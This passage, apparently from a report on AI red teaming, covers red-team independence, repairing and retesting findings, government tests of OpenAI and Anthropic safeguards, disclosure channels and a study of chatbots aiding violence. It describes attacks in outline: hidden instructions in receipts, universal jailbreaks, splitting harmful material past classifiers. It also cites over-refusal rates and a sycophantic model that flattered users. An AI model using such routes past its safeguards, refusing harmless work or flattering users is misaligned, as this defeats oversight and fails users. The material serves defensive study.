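| Coordinated disclosure | Settles who is responsible for it and keeps the team informed | Carries it out if responsible, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

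Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing on a date after which it may be published. Sinha and colleagues also advise that red teams testing for psychological harms avoid exposing their members to disturbing content and provide them with recovery services.

Written duties would have helped in some of the Chinese cases. If the rules for the weather software had allowed attacks on the back end, the managers would have had to break an agreement to stop them. But the red team must also put the host's goals first, and a host that fears a finding about its architecture can leave the architecture out of scope. The list includes no deadline for repairs and no rule for who decides when the two sides disagree.

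It also suits two separate organisations better than an employee and a boss. A company is unlikely to sue an employee who reports a flaw, but it may give them a poor appraisal or decline to renew their contract.

### Testing earlier

Ren and colleagues mainly recommend involving red teams throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. OpenAI has moved some of its testing in this direction. When it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The result changed how OpenAI's staff worked weeks before any customer had the model. Jackson notes that OpenAI also paused the development of models over concerns like those about GPT-6.1.

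OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. They begin with sandboxes, isolated environments that contain the model during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring follow when staff start to use the model, and protections against large-scale misuse follow when the public does.

Early tests can't replace a test of the finished product. OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. The company's early assessment was that the combination had made the model flatter users, so a red team that had examined each change months earlier might have approved all of them.

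Involving testers earlier can also make inertia worse. Testers who work with the developers from the first design meeting will know the system well, but they will also have had a year to adopt the developers' assumptions. A company could bring in new people for the final test, but they would arrive when changes are most expensive and resistance is strongest.

### Reporting to someone outside the product team

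A red team that reports to the product director depends on the person with the most to lose from a delay. The US Navy's submarine red team avoided this by answering to a senior official outside the programme who could order corrections. Being an outsider is not enough to protect testers from pressure. The two contract testers in China came under some of the heaviest pressure in the study, even though they did not belong to the organisations they tested, because whoever commissioned the work could still tell them to stop.

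OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from across the company. It can ask for more tests or stronger protections before a release, according to OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to a progress report OpenAI (2025) prepared for a summit in Paris.

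This means a finding does not have to go through the product team. But the group advises the same leaders who are responsible for the company's revenue. The committee can also use its power only if it learns about the problem, and it may receive a summary after several people have decided what to leave out. A company could reduce that risk by sending the committee the red team's original report along with the summary.

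Such arrangements also depend on particular teams and posts surviving. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Ali and colleagues found that a reorganisation can leave ethics staff without the one senior person who understood their work, and the same can happen to red teamers.

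### Escalation and protection for people who object

A right to escalate lets a tester take a finding past a manager who has dismissed it. To be of much use, the right needs a deadline for a written answer and a named recipient with authority over the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions escalation by employees as one way of detecting a possible safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user reports. The company then assesses and responds to the incident under an internal plan. The published framework does not specify whether the employee gets an answer or what a tester can do about a disputed finding before release, though OpenAI may have internal rules on this.

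Escalation would probably have helped the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win, provided that someone higher up wanted to know the truth. It would have made less difference in the sycophancy case, because the decision-makers already knew the testers were uneasy. They needed a rule about how much weight to give that unease, which OpenAI adopted afterwards. If testers escalate every disagreement, senior staff will soon stop reading the reports, so a company might allow escalation only for findings above an agreed severity.

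Few red teamers will use a right to object if they expect to be punished for it. Interns and contractors are especially exposed, because a manager can simply let their term end without renewing it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies insecure contracts, limited health benefits and confidentiality agreements as obstacles to safe working conditions, and suggests that more stable employment might also make red teaming more effective. Companies could protect red teamers by having someone outside the product team decide their appraisals and renewals, so that a manager would need a second manager's cooperation to punish a tester for objecting.

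Red teamers also need protection from the material they read and watch. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) compares them to content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Most of the organisations in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. At the online shopping company, men who found AI-generated pornography distressing were reassigned or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. This practice does not reduce the distress, and it can fill a team with people who have learned not to complain.

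### What independence can cost

The case against a separate red team is that people who work beside the developers get more done. At the company with the virtual clothes app, the same team simulated attacks, recorded the results and worked out where and how to fix the problems. An independent unit would have to write a report, find the right engineer and persuade that engineer that the problem matters. It may also get access later and hear less, because developers become careful about what they say around people who can delay their launch.

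Red teams can also gain influence by being useful. One of the Chinese contract testers began using ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many convincing variants, which gave his small team far more material for its attacks. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. His team also surveyed users and found that an elderly person who received one false warning was unlikely to trust the technology again, which may matter even to a product manager who is unmoved by talk of harm.

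But this kind of influence works best for findings that are easy to fix. The team with the clothes app could repair the bugs it found, but the weather project's problem was in its architecture, which nobody on the project could repair. A redesign would have taken a lot of work even with everyone's goodwill. When a finding requires that much work, someone has to be able to make the product team take it on against its wishes.

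A large company can have some testers who work alongside the developers and a smaller group that reports elsewhere and tests the final product. The independent group can still know the system well if somebody powerful insists on its access, as the submarine red team did with a senior official behind it and access to the programme's details. In a start-up with twenty employees, the only person above the product team may be the founder, who also wants the launch. No internal reporting line would make the testers independent of the founder, who would have to give the power to delay a release to a board member or someone outside the company.

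## Repairing what was found and testing the repair

Once someone with authority has ordered a change, the developers still have to decide where to make it. In July 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought the product's other protections would keep attackers from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method of misleading the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI reported the attack at once, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

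The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws. If CAISI had found only that the agent was easy to mislead, there would have been no faulty code to correct, and the repair would probably have taken longer.

### Five places to make a repair

In the invented hotel example, the developers dealt with the hidden text in receipts by making every refund wait for a human's approval. They had other options:

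| Where | Possible repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model to ignore instructions in uploaded documents | Some wordings may still work |
| Filter | Add a second program that blocks suspicious receipts | It may miss disguised text or block honest receipts |
| Tool permissions | Limit the agent to refunds of $50 | Attackers can collect many small refunds |
| Account rules | Suspend customers who upload such receipts | They can open new accounts |
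| Product design | Require a human's approval | Busy staff may approve refunds without checking |

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, advises developers to assume that a language model may produce any output once it reads untrusted material. On that assumption, training and filters make the refund trick less likely to work, while the $50 limit and the human's approval reduce the damage when it does.

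In one of their cases, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources. The developers updated the component to remove the flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which limits what an attacker could do with any future flaw in it.

Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. By October 2024 the red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" (Bullwinkel et al.) does not report how many risks these operations found, how many the product teams fixed or how long the fixes took.

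Developers often combine several kinds of repair. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, describes training the model to refuse clearly harmful requests for help with cyberattacks and adding a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts and reserves the most advanced help for verified security professionals. It concedes that action against accounts is imprecise and can affect people who are defending their own systems.

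The same document shows how one safeguard can catch attacks that another misses. Expert testers who kept attacking GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse could still make the model itself fail, but a classifier that sorts content into harmful and harmless identified the relevant attacks. The protection therefore depended on the classifier staying switched on.

### Repairs after government testing

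The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it access to prototypes, to models without some of their guardrails, and to the written reasoning of the company's internal monitors. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in detail. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further.

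OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests, but these now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings during development. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, though one with many accounts might last longer.

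Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models. The government testers found several ways past early versions, and Anthropic patched some of these individually. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Blocking that single attack would have been quicker, but the testers could then have looked for a close variant.

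OpenAI did not disclose what it changed in ChatGPT Agent, whether CAISI repeated its attack, or how many of the UK reports led to a repair. Anthropic gave no repair times. Neither company published failure rates measured after these repairs. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' accounts for the findings. NIST did the same, adding that the accounts described "concrete security improvements". Both institutes therefore publicly endorsed the work, but the evidence that the repairs succeeded comes from the companies that made them.

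### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A flaw in ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time, so an engineer can trace it to its cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when a prompt draws a harmful answer from an AI model, the testers may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. Repeating the prompt helps testers estimate that likelihood. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

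Retraining can make a harmful answer less likely, but it usually doesn't reduce the probability to zero. Microsoft repeatedly retrained Phi-3, a family of small language models it released in 2024. Its developers assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them and ran standard tests. They passed the best versions to a separate red team, then used that team's findings to prepare more examples. Microsoft reported in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) that the models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds.

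That figure may overstate how well the repair worked. Microsoft measured it on prompts the red team had used, and had prepared some of the training examples specifically to reduce risks the same team had reported. A model can improve more on familiar attacks than on new ones. But the red team had written those prompts to provoke harmful answers, so ordinary users would have met fewer failures both before and after the repair.

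It is hard to predict how far a repair will extend beyond the tested wording. Microsoft's red team tested another model that could read images as well as text. The model usually refused dangerous requests in writing but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. By contrast, the safety training of Phi-3.5, a later version of Phi-3, carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although Microsoft had done it only in English. A role-playing attack spread over several turns still worked in all four languages.

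Developers can also add a small component to a model without retraining the whole model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes such a patch for three openly available models. On the paper's own test set, attacks succeeded 68 to 70% of the time before the patch and never afterwards. Instructing the models to be safe, without the patch, reduced the success rate only to 28 to 57%. The patch matched the result of a fully safety-trained model, but attacks outside this test set might still succeed.

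### What a repair can cost

A model that refuses everything would pass any test for harmful answers, so Microsoft also tested Phi-3 on 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-small, the medium-sized of the three models, refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. The Mistral model refused hardly any of the harmless prompts but only 4% of the harmful ones. The two refusal rates tended to rise together, though not in fixed proportion. Meta's Llama 3, for example, refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

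Anthropic met the same problem with its classifiers. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it needed 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million.

Further adversarial testing revealed attacks that got past these classifiers by splitting harmful material into innocent-looking pieces or disguising the answer. These attacks worked partly because one classifier checked the questions and another checked the answers, and an answer can look harmless without its question. Anthropic replaced the two with a single classifier that checks both together. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers but needed 50% more computing.

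To reduce computing costs, Anthropic added a first check that needs little computing power. It uses the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious conversations to the more demanding classifiers. The final system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless questions. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, and no universal jailbreak. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but they cover the repair's drawbacks as well as its benefits, which makes them more useful than a success rate alone.

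### Working out a retest

Suppose a model fails in 5% of attempts before a repair, and testers then make 50 attempts without a failure. By the calculation in the address example, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is now below about 6%, which is higher than the rate they started with. If the developers had changed nothing, 50 attempts would still produce no failures about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). A company that retested 20 useless repairs this way would have about an 80% chance of passing at least one.

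More attempts help quickly:

| Clean attempts after the repair | Chance of this if the repair did nothing | Chance of this if the repair halved the rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 3% |
| 300 | About 1 in 5 million | 0.05% | 1% |

A hundred attempts without a failure are good evidence that the repair had some effect, but showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 such attempts, as in the address example.

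These numbers apply only to the kind of input that the testers used. If they repeat the original prompt 300 times, they may learn only that the developers have blocked that prompt. They could instead write 30 versions and try each ten times. They would then almost certainly catch a version that works half the time, but would have only a 40% chance of catching one that works 5% of the time. As a compromise, they could repeat the original prompt 300 times and test new versions as well. The developers should not see the new versions before the retest, or they may repair only the original prompt and those versions.

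The retest also needs harmless requests, and for these 300 may be far too few. If a repair causes extra refusals at the same rate as Anthropic's first classifiers did, 300 harmless requests will produce about one extra refusal on average, which nobody would notice. A company with many customers can get a better estimate by first trying the repaired system on a small share of real traffic.

### When attackers adapt

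Skilled attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent, and the tenth may be much better than the first. The effort they need to succeed is therefore more informative than their success rate per attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about security in general, where the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other, for certain kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across generations of models, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results come from a government body rather than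 a developer, but they compare whole models, so it is unclear how much any particular repair contributed.

UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received was misconfigured.

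OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from its other campaigns with external testers. Those testers were also experts, so this is relevant evidence, but it is not a retest of the attack that UK AISI had found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had meanwhile concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. OpenAI at least disclosed this gap in testing, which many readers would not have suspected from its statement that it had updated the safeguards. A release rule could have required OpenAI to send UK AISI a working copy and wait for a retest.

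### From one repair to hundreds

The loop that Majumdar and colleagues recommend begins with tracking and ranking findings, since an organisation may have many of them. Staff record the inputs that caused each failure, who is responsible for fixing it, when the fix is due and the result of each retest. They rank findings by harm as well as frequency. A flaw that exposes a patient's records in 1% of attempts probably deserves attention before one that produces a rude answer in 20%.

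Majumdar and colleagues want a dedicated blue team to make repairs, working with the red team until the system is retired. They also want the organisation to keep watching for changes in the system's behaviour after release. A repair that passed its retest may need another one when the developers update the model, because the update could undo it. Much of this advice comes from computer security, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that security practices may not transfer well to probabilistic systems.

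Records from ordinary software show how long it takes to get from report to fix when engineers know how to make the repair. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public records for *SoK*, a review of AI-assisted research on software vulnerabilities. One set comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software companies and gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes. Google's Chrome developers are faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days for reports from outsiders in 2026.

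These times have held fairly steady even though the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. AI agents can now find flaws and write patches without human help. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The median still hasn't fallen, which suggests that writing the patch may not be the slowest part of the process, and that people need much of the time to judge reports, test patches and schedule releases.

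Whether anyone fixes a flaw at all seems to depend partly on how the report arrives. Maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, fixed 58 to 94% of flaws when a programme selected its reports carefully or had built its testing into their routine. When outsiders sent reports in bulk, they fixed only 5 to 26%. Some of the figures that Lbath and colleagues collected are:

| Source of the reports | How they reach maintainers | Share fixed |
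|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 82 of 87 (94%) |
| OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | Part of the maintainers' routine | 16,952 of 23,907 (71%) within 90 days |
| syzbot, an automated tester of the Linux kernel | In bulk | 2,168 of 8,387 (26%) within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 464 of 1,871 (25%) |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 165 of 3,216 (5%) |

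Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of reporting may explain only part of the gap. Maintainers may still repair many of the flaws that Anthropic reported, because its count runs to November 2026. Even so, automated red teaming of AI models can produce thousands of findings as easily as automated software testing does. UK AISI discussed about a dozen detailed reports with OpenAI at weekly meetings, and these look more like the selected reports at the top of the table. Lbath and colleagues advise people who use AI to find flaws to confirm each flaw and propose a fix before reporting it.

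Some released fixes are incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. Even a good fix protects nobody until users install it, and in large organisations it can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. AI companies that run their models themselves can change them for all their customers at once, but they lose this advantage when they publish a model for others to download.

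### Nine open cases in airport security

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over US airport security from the FAA, also inherited the problem of reports that led to little change. Its staff test screeners by trying to smuggle guns and simulated bombs past them. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA had no systematic process for ensuring that anyone considered the testers' recommendations or for recording its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

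In 2015, the TSA set up a process for dealing with system-wide vulnerabilities. Its inspectors submitted nine that they had found in covert tests, but by September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. GAO attributed the delays partly to the lack of deadlines and of any procedure for ensuring that officials met them.

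Between May 2015 and June 2019, the TSA identified 62 risks, from covert tests and reports on new threats, that might call for different training. It changed its courses in response to 56 of them, HSToday reported. Some repairs were therefore happening outside the formal process. But one department can retrain screeners by itself, while fixing a system-wide weakness may need several offices to cooperate. A new course also doesn't guarantee that screeners will find more guns.

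After GAO's review, the TSA rewrote its rules for handling vulnerabilities. The committee in charge now had 60 days from receiving a vulnerability to name an owner and establish a plan for reducing the risk. Each vulnerability got an executive sponsor from the agency, and the TSA would review progress every quarter. If the work missed its milestones, the case would go to a group that included the head of the agency.

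The TSA also found that some of its test results were too unreliable to support conclusions about the country as a whole. It developed a new programme with specially trained testers, standard test items and a sample of airports, and collected the first results in early 2020. From April 2020 it reported results to the committee in charge of vulnerabilities and the security directors at airports. Without comparable tests, the agency could not have known whether a repair had helped screeners find a larger share of weapons.

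GAO marked all nine of its recommendations as implemented because the TSA had adopted the new procedures. It did not report how many of the nine vulnerabilities the agency had fixed. A bill printed in the Congressional Record (2019) would have required the TSA to give Congress a repair date for each vulnerability or explain that a full repair was impossible, and to report the results of any later covert tests of the repair.

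## Findings reported by outside researchers and journalists

CAISI's testers were already working with OpenAI when they broke into ChatGPT Agent and knew whom to tell, but uninvited outsiders may not. Suppose a doctoral student finds that four companies' chatbots will write convincing letters from a bank's fraud department if she presents the request as a half-finished template. Scammers could use this trick, so she wants all four companies to fix it before it becomes widely known. She has to work out where to report it, and she may have broken the companies' terms of use by finding it.

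### Where to send a report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying parts of a model through its public interface) and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection (hidden instructions, as in the hotel example). Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, such as the student's template. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies involved harmful content, not technical flaws.

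The fullest comparison of reporting channels is in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It also draws on consultations held between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen of the experts were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, bounty platforms and similar bodies.

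Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine had a route to publication, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations:

| Reporting system | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Process for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | No | No | No |
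| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT, a security coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | 9 | No | Yes | No |
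| OECD framework, not yet a public form | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Anthropic's and CERT's systems offered all three. OpenAI's form for harmful content, probably the right one for the student's fake letters, offered none.

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems in the design of these systems:

1. Researchers often don't know that a channel exists, or whether they can use it anonymously and publish later.
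2. The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its reward programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere.
3. The forms ask for anything from seven pieces of information to 53, and often leave out what developers need. Claude comes in several versions and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, but most forms ask only for a model's name.
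4. Recipients seldom pass reports on, so the person who found the flaw has to notify every affected company.
5. Few systems explain what to do about sexual images of children, which a researcher may break the law merely by possessing or attaching to a report.

Reporting one vulnerability to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT and the AI Incident Database would mean completing at least 37 required fields on five forms, so a volunteer might reasonably submit only one.

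### Legal risk

A company's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and these terms can cover much of what a careful tester does. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

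Researchers who look for ordinary security flaws have had more protection. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But someone who shows that a chatbot writes fraudulent letters may not count as a security researcher, and the policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

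A safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, would cover those risks. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reporting programmes for others, published a standard version for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of use, and to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so the student would need all four companies to adopt it, and adopting it would not commit them to fixing anything.

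### Waiting for a repair

Figures on how companies respond to reports of jailbreaks are hard to find. Some of the closest evidence concerns MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) followed 53 vulnerabilities in these servers. Developers gave 33 high priority and eight low priority. They responded to nine more without fixing them and never responded to the other three. Fixes took an average of 37 days. When data collection ended, the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days.

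These were flaws in code, and companies may take longer to address weaknesses in the models themselves. According to Piao and colleagues, an earlier group of researchers told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

Even if one company fixes the flaw quickly, the student still has to persuade three others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A company that warns its rivals saves them the work of finding the flaw and may have to admit that its own model had it.

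### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main plan for dealing with these failures, in three proposals. Its 34 authors include lawyers, security specialists and machine-learning researchers.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that researchers use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement. The report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful answers, it should also state how often they appear. For example, a student who found a prompt template that produces harmful letters would report that it worked in 31 of 50 attempts on one model, rather than sending a screenshot of the worst letter.

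Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, with a safe harbour for testers who follow the rules. The programmes would borrow from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel say an ordinary company email address is not enough, because researchers need to be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and repairs the flaw.

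The third proposal is a shared centre to coordinate disclosure. It would send each report to everyone who might have to act, including developers of similar models and companies that build products on them. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time.

### One form for many recipients

The FLARE-AI system is an attempt to build the standard report and some of the shared coordination. Its form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the system blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, and the type determines the questions that follow. Only six fields are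 required, but a researcher can complete up to 30.

The system then suggests recipients: the developer of any model named in the report, CERT for a security vulnerability, and the incident databases for harm that has already happened. The student could select all four companies and send them the same machine-readable report, or download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

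No data yet show that FLARE-AI's reporting form leads to faster repairs. During the consultations, security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on the number of reports, the speed of triage and the quality of coordination to future research. The form should help a finding reach the right people with enough detail to reproduce it. How they respond depends on their employers, because FLARE-AI cannot require an answer or a repair.

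### What developers have adopted

Developers have taken up parts of the 2025 plan, but they narrowly limit what they accept. OpenAI now runs a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older programme for security flaws. According to SecurityWeek, the new bounty covers, among other things, abuse of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, such as Codex and the Atlas browser. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* notes that OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms. One of these has become a continuing programme on biological risks, in which OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

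OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition keeps OpenAI from paying for complaints it can do nothing about, but it also favours flaws that are easy to fix. The student could argue that her template leads directly to fraud, but she might struggle to name a single change that would prevent it.

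Anthropic's model-safety bounty was still invitation-only when Longpre and colleagues described it. Google and Microsoft also pay for reports of some AI flaws. HackerOne's announcement of its safe harbour listed Anthropic as a customer but named no adopters of the safe harbour.

Coordination has progressed less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting to it. But companies can take part in such a system and still ignore the reports.

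### Objections to opening the door

Making reports easier to send could overwhelm the few people who have to read them. Security researchers consulted for FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise them. A form that can reach dozens of recipients at once might make the problem worse, especially if AI agents fill it in.

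Evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that companies did not fix flaws more slowly after the number disclosed doubled. But it counted only fixed and disclosed flaws, so it would miss a growing backlog of neglected reports. Maintainers leave most reports sent in bulk unfixed, but Lbath and colleagues also found that Chrome's developers fixed reports naming an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than they fixed outsiders' reports in general. The quality of a report may matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

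Publication carries another risk, because a jailbreak that works on four chatbots is still useful to criminals after one company has blocked it. Coordinated disclosure reduces this risk, but companies will often want to delay publication, sometimes for good reasons. A deadline puts little pressure on a company that can move it just by asking. Companies typically release fixes for flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative in the last weeks before its deadline, which suggests that many finish because the deadline is near. A coordination centre could disclose on time that the flaw exists and name the companies that have not fixed it, while withholding the exact prompt for longer.

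Some people may also claim to be researchers to collect dangerous answers without losing their accounts. The safe harbour in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* would protect only people who follow the rules of engagement, but an honest researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts during testing. Requiring testers to report promptly would help to tell them apart, though this would be harder to enforce against anonymous testers, who may have the best reasons to want protection.

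### Ten chatbots and a news story

Outsiders can also take their findings to the press without first reporting them privately. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit campaign group, did this with CNN after testing ten popular chatbots, and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they used accounts in the United States and Ireland and analysed more than 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot. The prompts contained warning signs that a chatbot could have noticed, such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of misogynist online groups, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

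Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots tested gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Eight of the ten helped more often than not, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude usually refused. Claude discouraged the supposed attackers in 76% of responses. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

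Gizmodo called the results alarming but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. The term "actionable assistance" also covers answers of very different severity, which a severity scale would separate. ChatGPT gave campus maps, which many universities publish themselves, to a user asking about school violence. Gemini advised that metal shrapnel is typically more lethal, in a scenario about bombing a synagogue. The maps are still troubling because the user had given ChatGPT reason to suspect what he wanted them for.

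The companies replied quickly. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, according to The Verge. OpenAI and Google said that they had introduced new models since the tests, implying that the results were out of date. Developers regularly replace their models, so a new model is weak evidence that the test led to a fix. Meta's reply is better evidence because the company connected its change to the finding, but it did not say what the change was.

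### Whether anyone checked

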